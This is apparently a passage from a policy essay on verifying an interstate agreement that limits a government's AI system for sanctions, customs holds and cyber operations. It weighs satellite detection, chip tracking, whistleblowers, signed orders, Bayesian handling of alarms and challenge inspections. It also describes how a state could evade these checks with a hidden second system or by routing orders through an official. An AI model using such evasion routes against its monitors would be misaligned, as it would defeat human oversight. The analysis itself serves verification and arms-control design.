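State A's four limits apply only to "the system", so State A could run other systems without breaking the agreement. Before State B searches for a second system, the agreement needs a fifth clause, such as "State A takes measures of these kinds against State B only through the declared system."

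Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if nobody has deliberately concealed them. Such a site needs large cooling towers or water chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. With 100 chips, the installation fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive exterior. An image-recognition program they cite found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

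The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But State A's second system could run on eight chips, which draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as three or four electric kettles. It would not stand out in satellite images or electricity records.

Tracking chips avoids the need to recognise a building. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to their owners. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips would be enough for 125,000 servers like State A's.

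Even a complete register would not help State B much. Suppose State A has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved eight of them. If inspectors check the location of 1,000 chosen at random, they have about an 8 per cent chance of discovering that any are missing. State A might not need to move them, because a register shows where a chip is, not what it does, so the second system could run on a server in the weather service. Baker and colleagues also suggest that a register could exempt people who use only a few chips, which would leave out State A's server.

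### People and intelligence

A hidden server still needs people to install it, feed it reports and carry out its orders, and whistleblower programmes try to reach those people. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly and in person, to make it harder for a state to silence someone who wants to report a breach. An employee could read the state's declaration on a screen that neither government's representative can see, then tell the inspectors whether it is true. The programme could also pay rewards, but only for reports that inspectors can confirm independently, because people might otherwise invent violations.

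The chance that a secret second system leaks depends heavily on how many people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each person who knew a secret had an independent 2 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, a project of that size would almost certainly leak within the year. If State A's second system needed only 12 people, the chance would be about 22 per cent. The real figure might be lower, because State A would choose those 12 carefully and watch them.

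State A would also have to make such reports legal, because an official who tells a foreign inspector about a secret cyber unit would ordinarily risk a long prison sentence. A law could protect reports to the neutral body that concern only the agreed limits, but an official might reasonably doubt that State A would obey that law in a crisis.

Interviews can expose a breach without anyone deciding to report it. Inspectors could ask three customs officers separately who ordered a particular hold and how the order reached them. If two describe the declared system and the third mentions a telephone call, the inspectors can follow up the discrepancy. Baker and colleagues would restrict interviews to agreed questions so that inspectors don't use them to collect other secrets. They do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

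Intelligence is the only one of the six layers that State B could use without State A's cooperation. An intercepted message or an agent in the ministry could reveal an undeclared server. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. But State B may be unable to show its evidence to anyone else without exposing its source, and State A can dismiss an accusation made without evidence.

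### Controlling the points where measures are issued

A hidden system cannot affect State B until someone or something carries out its orders. A customs officer has to hold the shipment and a bank has to block the account. There are far fewer of these points than places to hide a server, and checks there work whether a computer or a person made the decision. In the worked example, the two states could arrange them like this:

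1. The declared system's blocking program signs every order it releases, including orders that an official has approved.
2. The customs service and the banks accept an order against a company in State B only if it carries that signature. A short program that both states have read does the checking.
3. The same program sends State B a hash of each accepted order.
4. Neutral staff visit a few customs posts and banks without warning, list the shipments and accounts that are blocked that day, and ask for the signed order behind each one.

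The visits are necessary because State A controls the customs computers. They also involve many more people than the hidden server, which twelve engineers may keep secret. State A would have to explain unsigned orders to officers at dozens of posts, and any of them might mention the orders in an interview.

The arrangement must allow ordinary law enforcement. State A's customs officers inspect some shipments for drugs, and its courts freeze the accounts of suspected fraudsters, including some from State B. The courts give written reasons for these orders, which neutral staff can read. Routine customs inspections are easier to misuse, because an officer can pick almost any shipment without explaining why.

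State B could look for an unusual number of inspections. Suppose its companies send 10,000 shipments a month and State A normally inspects 2 per cent of them, or 200. Chance would typically move that number up or down by about 14, so 60 extra inspections would stand out clearly but two would not.

State A could instead choose routine inspections by lottery, using public random numbers drawn after exporters have registered their shipments. Any inspection outside the lottery would need a recorded reason or a signed order. This would expose even a single disguised measure, but would also make it harder for customs officers to act on a hunch about a smuggler.

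Cyber operations have no equivalent of the customs post, because an operator can break into a network in State B using a laptop and a rented server in a third country. State A could require its military cyber unit to send all its commands through one monitored link, and the traffic-recording device could keep a hash of each. State B could then check what the unit did through that link, but the records would not cover a contractor working from a flat.

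An official can also act as a go-between, entering a measure recommended by the second system into the declared system as his own idea and signing it. The order would have a valid signature and pass every check at the bank. If the measure was within the declared limits, State B might not mind. But the official's approval would mean little if he always did what the hidden system recommended. To detect this, State B could only look for the signs of careless approval that it already looks for in the declared system.

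### A clean system beside a hidden one

Suppose State A keeps its declared system within every limit for a year, while 12 people run a second system on one server in a ministry basement. The second system takes 40 measures against State B: 25 customs holds disguised as routine inspections, 10 account freezes and 5 cyber intrusions.

| Check | Would it notice the second system? |
|---|---|
| Re-running recorded decisions | No. Every recorded decision really came from the declared model |
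| Traffic recording and current measurement in the declared room | No, because the second system runs elsewhere. They might notice it if it shared the declared computers |
| Satellite images and electricity records | No. One server is too small |
| Chip tracking | Probably not. Inspectors would have to pick one of its few chips by chance and find it missing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Perhaps, with a 22 per cent chance that one of the 12 talks, on the assumption above |
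| Intelligence | Perhaps, but State B cannot calculate the chance |
| Controls at banks | Yes, if the banks refuse unsigned orders or inspectors find one of the 10 freezes |
| Controls at customs posts | Not if officers may inspect any shipment they like. Yes, if they need a reason or an order for inspections outside a lottery |
| State B's own list of measures it has felt | Yes for the freezes. It would include the holds, but State A could call them routine |

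The declared system would pass inspection, and all its test results and proofs would be genuine. The 10 freezes would be most likely to expose State A, because the affected companies would complain and State A could produce neither a signed order nor a court's reasons.

If State A expected these checks, it would stop the freezes, and a customs lottery would discourage the holds, but it could continue the intrusions. If State B has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each intrusion, as in the earlier example, it has a 67 per cent chance of noticing at least one of the five. But it might not be able to tell whether State A was responsible, let alone whether a machine or a person had chosen the target. If State A used a second system only for hacking, State B would depend on its own network defences, its intelligence service and the chance that one of the 12 people reveals the system.

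## Deciding whether a limit was broken

Suppose State B's inspectors find a frozen account in State A but no signed order or court's reasons for freezing it. State A may be running a second system, or a bank clerk may have lost the paperwork. State B has to decide how much this should change its opinion of State A, and then how to respond.

### How much an alarm should count

Suppose State B thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that State A will cheat in a given year. State B's checks raise an alarm in 80 per cent of the years in which State A cheats and in 5 per cent of the years in which it doesn't.

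In 1,000 such years, State A would cheat in 100, and the checks would raise an alarm in 80 of those. They would also raise 45 false alarms in the 900 years without cheating. Since 80 of the 125 alarms are genuine, an alarm raises the chance of cheating from 10 to 64 per cent. The other 875 years would give a clean result, and State A would have cheated in 20 of them, so a clean result lowers the chance to about 2.3 per cent. This way of updating a belief is called Bayes' rule.

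The answer depends heavily on what State B believed at the start:

| Chance of cheating, in State B's view | After an alarm | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent (a trusting government) | 14 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 64 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| 50 per cent (a hostile government) | 94 per cent | 17 per cent |

After the same alarm, a trusting government would suspect a mistake and a hostile one would be nearly certain of cheating, though both would have reasoned correctly. The neutral body could avoid some of this dispute by reporting how strong the evidence is. Here, an alarm is 16 times as likely if State A is cheating (80 per cent) as if it is not (5 per cent), and each government can use that figure to update its own starting belief.

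More evidence brings the two governments' estimates closer together. After a second alarm from an independent check, the trusting government would put the chance of cheating at 72 per cent and the hostile one at 99.6 per cent. But if both checks relied on the same faulty clock, the second alarm would add no new evidence.

Reducing false alarms would help State B more than catching more cheats. If the chance that State A had cheated was 10 per cent before the check, catching every cheat while keeping false alarms at 5 per cent would raise the chance that it had cheated, given an alarm, only from 64 to 69 per cent. Cutting false alarms to 0.5 per cent instead would raise it to 95 per cent. With monthly checks and 5 per cent false alarms, an honest State A would have a 46 per cent chance of being falsely accused at least once a year.

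A clean result is weak evidence against cheating that the checks would probably miss. If State B's hostile government puts the chance of an undeclared system at 50 per cent, and its checks have only a 10 per cent chance of detecting one, a clean result lowers its estimate to just under 49 per cent.

### Setting the standard in advance

If a government waits for an alarm before deciding how much evidence is enough, its decision may depend on the politics of the moment. In a hypothetical agreement for monitoring AI training, described in War on the Rocks, the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be.

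Nuclear inspectors already work to standards of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium that is not highly enriched. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture.

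The second standard is timeliness. The less time a state would need to turn a material into metal parts for a weapon, the sooner inspectors must be able to notice a loss. The agency estimates that time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume the worst case, in which the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

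The third is the probability of detection. For each state, the agency can set a required chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a certain period. The chance at any one inspection need not be high. In the glossary's example, a fresh fuel inspection has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a gross defect. Two independent inspections would have a 75 per cent chance of detecting it if the defect remained.

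The agency also distinguishes an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, from a protracted one, in which it takes a little at a time. State A could break its cap in either way. The two states might agree on standards like these:

| Limit | Significant breach | State B should know within | Required chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval above level 3 | One level 4 or 5 measure without prior approval | 24 hours | 90 per cent |
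| Cap of 20, abrupt breach | 30 automatic measures in 24 hours | 1 hour | 95 per cent |
| Cap of 20, protracted breach | More than 20 automatic measures on ten days in a year | 3 months | 90 per cent |
| Hospitals and nuclear command | One measure against a protected site | 1 hour | 95 per cent |
| 30 days' notice | One unannounced change to the model, its instructions or the blocking program | 24 hours | 95 per cent |

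The numbers are invented, and two governments would have to negotiate their own. A day with 21 automatic measures would still break the cap, but State A would only have to explain it. Without the protracted standard, State A could take 29 measures every day.

The deadlines depend on how soon State B might act on what it sees. No inspector could prevent a level 5 attack that shuts down a payment network in minutes, but State B might learn within the hour that no official had approved the attack, before choosing how to retaliate. However, Baker and colleagues estimate that for most methods, detecting a breach ten times sooner costs about ten times as much. They see little point in saving a few hours if governments will then deliberate for days.

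State B could not meet all of these standards. If it detects only 20 per cent of covert intrusions, it cannot have a 95 per cent chance of detecting one against its nuclear command. State B can at least see where its checks fall short if it writes the standards down.

### Fault, unauthorised act or state decision

The system may break a limit without State A's government intending it, because of a software fault or an official acting without authority. State B would need to know the cause, because a fault calls for repairing the software, an unauthorized act calls for removing the official's access, and a government decision to cheat calls for reconsidering the whole agreement.

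| Evidence | Fault | Official acting alone | State decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the decision | The recorded reports produce the same error again | The system proposes something else, or nothing | The system proposes something else, or State A withholds the reports |
| Signing keys and logins | Nothing unusual | One person's key, perhaps used at an odd hour | Several people's, in more than one institution |
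| Preparation | None | Little, and hidden from colleagues | Ministries acted beforehand, for example by moving State A's money out of banks in State B |
| State A's reaction | It reports the fault, reverses the measure and announces a repair | It reverses the measure and suspends the official | It delays access and leaves the measure in force |

State A could fake some of this evidence. It could dismiss an official who had only followed orders, or plant a fault for inspectors to reproduce later. It could also leave a real fault unrepaired because the errors suited it. State B should therefore examine incidents together as well as individually. If inspectors found 12 measures with the wrong grade, all of them too low, random error would be an unlikely explanation. If random errors were equally likely to raise or lower a grade, the chance that all 12 would be too low is 1 in 4,096. However,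 a single software flaw could still have lowered every grade.

The best evidence of a state decision often comes from people who took part in it, and it can arrive very late. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme employed more than 50,000 people but came to light only after one of them defected to Britain in 1989. In August 2025, after the Assad government in Syria had fallen, its former chemical weapons experts told inspectors about a site with undeclared items, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2026).

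### From a query to a report

After an alarm, State B could go through four stages. The first is a query, in which it asks State A to explain the frozen account. State A may simply produce the missing court order, but its reply may also settle nothing. On 5 March 2026, for example, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom formally requested clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Russia responded eight days later. The OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that France wrote to the organisation about the exchange again on 4 May.

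If the reply does not satisfy State B, the case can go to a consultative commission, a standing group of diplomats, officers and technical experts from both states that meets in private. The United States and Russia had one under the START I nuclear treaty. It usually met several times a year, either side could call a special session, and it decided by consensus. Wasil and colleagues write that the two countries settled their START I disputes through the commission and diplomatic channels. When the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance with New START in January 2023, that treaty's commission had not met since October 2021. A commission can clear up a misunderstanding between governments that want the agreement to survive, but either state can block it by not attending.

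The third stage is a challenge inspection, which State B can demand at short notice. Neutral staff might open the record of every account freeze that month, rather than a random sample, and compare each with the bank's own files. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they remeasure a plant's whole stock. Baker and colleagues point out that the expense of such an inspection gives the host a reason to keep its records in order. If doubts remained, the two states could let the tests release more than a "yes" or "no", or let more people read the files, though either would put State A's secrets at greater risk.

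State A might refuse the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal itself as a violation, so that State B would not have to prove what State A was hiding. But this rule would also punish a state like Iraq in the late 1990s, which obstructed inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programmes. State A should therefore be able to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question, as under managed access.

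Finally, the neutral body reports whether State A broke a limit, which of the three causes fits best and how strong the evidence is. It must be free to report that it could not tell. The report does not impose a penalty. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors report to its Board of Governors, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council, and only the Council can order sanctions. If State A had a veto on the Council, or an ally with one, State B would have to respond alone or persuade other countries to join it.

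Baker and colleagues also consider a partial penalty for ambiguous cases, to discourage a state from committing many small violations that are hard to prove. If there were a 64 per cent chance that State A had cheated, its cap might fall from 20 to 15 for three months. An honest State A would sometimes be penalised, so the penalty should be small.

### Challenge inspections that nobody requests

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state cannot refuse a challenge inspection. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop one only by a three-quarters majority (31 of its 41 members) within 12 hours. Yet according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state had requested a challenge inspection or an investigation of alleged use, the convention's other formal procedure, since the convention took effect in 1997.

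The organisation trains inspectors for both, including with live chemical agents. Its members have been less diligent. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not said where an inspection team should enter their country, and 107 had given no information on the radio frequencies it could use. When members suspected that chemical weapons had been used, they asked for improvised missions instead, in countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia and the United Kingdom.

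The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) points out that the organisation's staff have no power to start an investigation themselves, so a state has to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states do not use formal challenges when the violator has a great power as its patron.

Governments may also prefer not to wait for an inspection. On 14 April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed sites in Syria, a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law article, argues that the coalition should have asked for an inspection instead. Even with 12 hours' notice, an inspection would have taken eight and a half days if inspectors had used all the time allowed to reach and search a site.

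Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers for a future AI treaty, so that an anomaly in the monitoring of computers would start an inspection without any state having to accuse another. In the worked example, State B is more likely to be too eager to accuse State A than too timid. A fixed trigger would make an inspection look routine rather than hostile, and would stop State B from demanding inspections just to harass State A.

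There are good reasons to be wary of the proposal:

- **False alarms.** The current meter described earlier raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, it would start about 1,000 inspections a year.
- **Manipulation.** State A could cause harmless anomalies until inspectors stopped taking them seriously. State B could try to cause one when it wanted to see State A's records.
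- **Lost discretion.** Two governments in a tense week may prefer to settle a small breach quietly, and an automatic inspection would take that choice away.
- **Fewer agreements.** State A may refuse to sign if a machine can open its doors.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not settle how to calibrate the triggers. The two states could avoid much of the difficulty by limiting the triggers to events that need no statistical judgement, such as a missing hash, an unannounced change to the software or a frozen account with no matching record. Each event should first prompt an automatic query. An inspection would follow only if State A did not explain the anomaly within, say, 72 hours.

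### When State A changes the system

A finding applies only to the version that inspectors examined. Similarly, a state must send the IAEA an updated description of a nuclear plant whenever it plans a modification that matters for inspections. State A will change its system far more often than a state rebuilds a reactor, so the two states should decide how thoroughly to check each new version based on what changed.

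| Change | Fresh check | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Security repair outside the model and blocking program | Neutral staff compare the old and new files and record the new hash | Hours |
| New hospital on the list of forbidden targets | Neutral staff confirm that State A removed no other entry | Hours |
| New version of the blocking program | Inspectors read the code, check a new proof and run a few simulated days | Days |
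| New standing instructions, settings or data feeds | The full joint test | Weeks |
| New or retrained model | The full joint test, and new set-up recordings for any current meter | Weeks |

Standing instructions need the full test because fewer than 50 words of instructions can more than halve a small model's tendency to escalate, as the earlier experiment showed.

The 30 days' notice leaves just enough time for one full test. If each side writes 1,500 new scenarios at 20 minutes each, the work takes 500 hours per side, or about three weeks for four people. That leaves just over a week to run the test and study the results. If the new version fails, State A has to repair it and give notice again. The old version stays in use meanwhile, so each new version enters use at least a month after State A's engineers finish it.

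Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities advance in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need constant revision. If State A replaced its model every three months, the two sides would write 12,000 scenarios a year. This would take 4,000 hours of work, which is manageable. The more serious problem is that State B would never build up much experience of any one model. In three months a model makes about 2,500 real decisions. Even if inspectors found no breaches, the 95 per cent upper bound on the breach rate would be about 12 a year. After two years with the same model and 20,000 decisions without a breach, the bound would be 1.5 a year. State B might therefore insist that State A keep each model for at least a year.

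Urgent repairs cannot wait 30 days. State A could install such a repair at once and send State B the new hash the same day, but officials would have to approve every measure until the system had passed the relevant check. This requirement would discourage State A from calling an ordinary upgrade urgent.

### Acting before there is a finding

The system can freeze 60 accounts in ten minutes, but deciding whether it broke a limit can take months or much longer. The Syrian Network for Human Rights reports that Syria amended its declaration of chemical weapons on 15 June 2026, almost thirteen years after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The amendment confirmed the OPCW staff's conclusion, reached years earlier, that the original was neither accurate nor complete. The group adds that 19 of the 26 issues the staff had raised were still open at the end of June.

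A crisis also changes how State B reads the evidence. If troop movements raise its estimate of the chance of cheating from 10 to 50 per cent, the same alarm will raise it to 94 per cent instead of 64. State B would then be nearly certain that its rival had cheated, even though no one had investigated yet.

An incident channel, like the one the United States and China announced in September 2026, would at least let State A explain quickly, but the official making the call has to know what happened. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that American and Chinese AI companies do not yet provide the information the channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires the companies to report safety incidents to the government. In China, several agencies share authority over the companies, and many of the best technical experts work at private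 institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. If a contractor ran State A's system, State A would need to require the contractor to report a fault within minutes. State A could also use the channel to give a false explanation and delay State B's response while an attack continued.

An automatic pause does not depend on anyone's explanation. Suppose every order to State A's banks passes through a separate computer that counts the automatic freezes and blocks any after the twentieth. In the ten-minute fault, this computer would have spared 40 of the 60 companies even though the main cap had failed. It must not share software with the blocking program, or one error could disable both. It would stop the intrusions into the two ports only if cyber orders also passed through it.

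Like the cap, a pause could leave State A exposed if State B triggered it on purpose, so officials must still be able to approve measures by hand. Baker and colleagues discuss a broader precautionary pause, in which inspectors could demand that a state turn off some or all of its declared AI computers during an investigation. They would reserve this for extreme cases because of its economic cost. The broader pause would also not affect an undeclared system.

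State A could make mistakes less harmful by limiting automatic measures to those it can reverse. The system might freeze money but not confiscate it, or hold a shipment but not destroy it. With the 72-hour expiry suggested earlier, State A would not have to wait for a finding before releasing the 60 accounts. But even a measure that State A can reverse may do permanent damage. Fresh food can rot in a 72-hour customs hold, and a company that misses a payment may lose its main supplier. Officials may also use such measures more freely because they seem harmless.

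State B could follow the same rule in its first response, for example by freezing an equal sum of State A's money for 72 hours. If the neutral staff then confirmed a fault, both sides could release the accounts. The risk is that State A would learn that it could stage a fault, disrupt 60 companies for three days and lose only the use of some money for that time.
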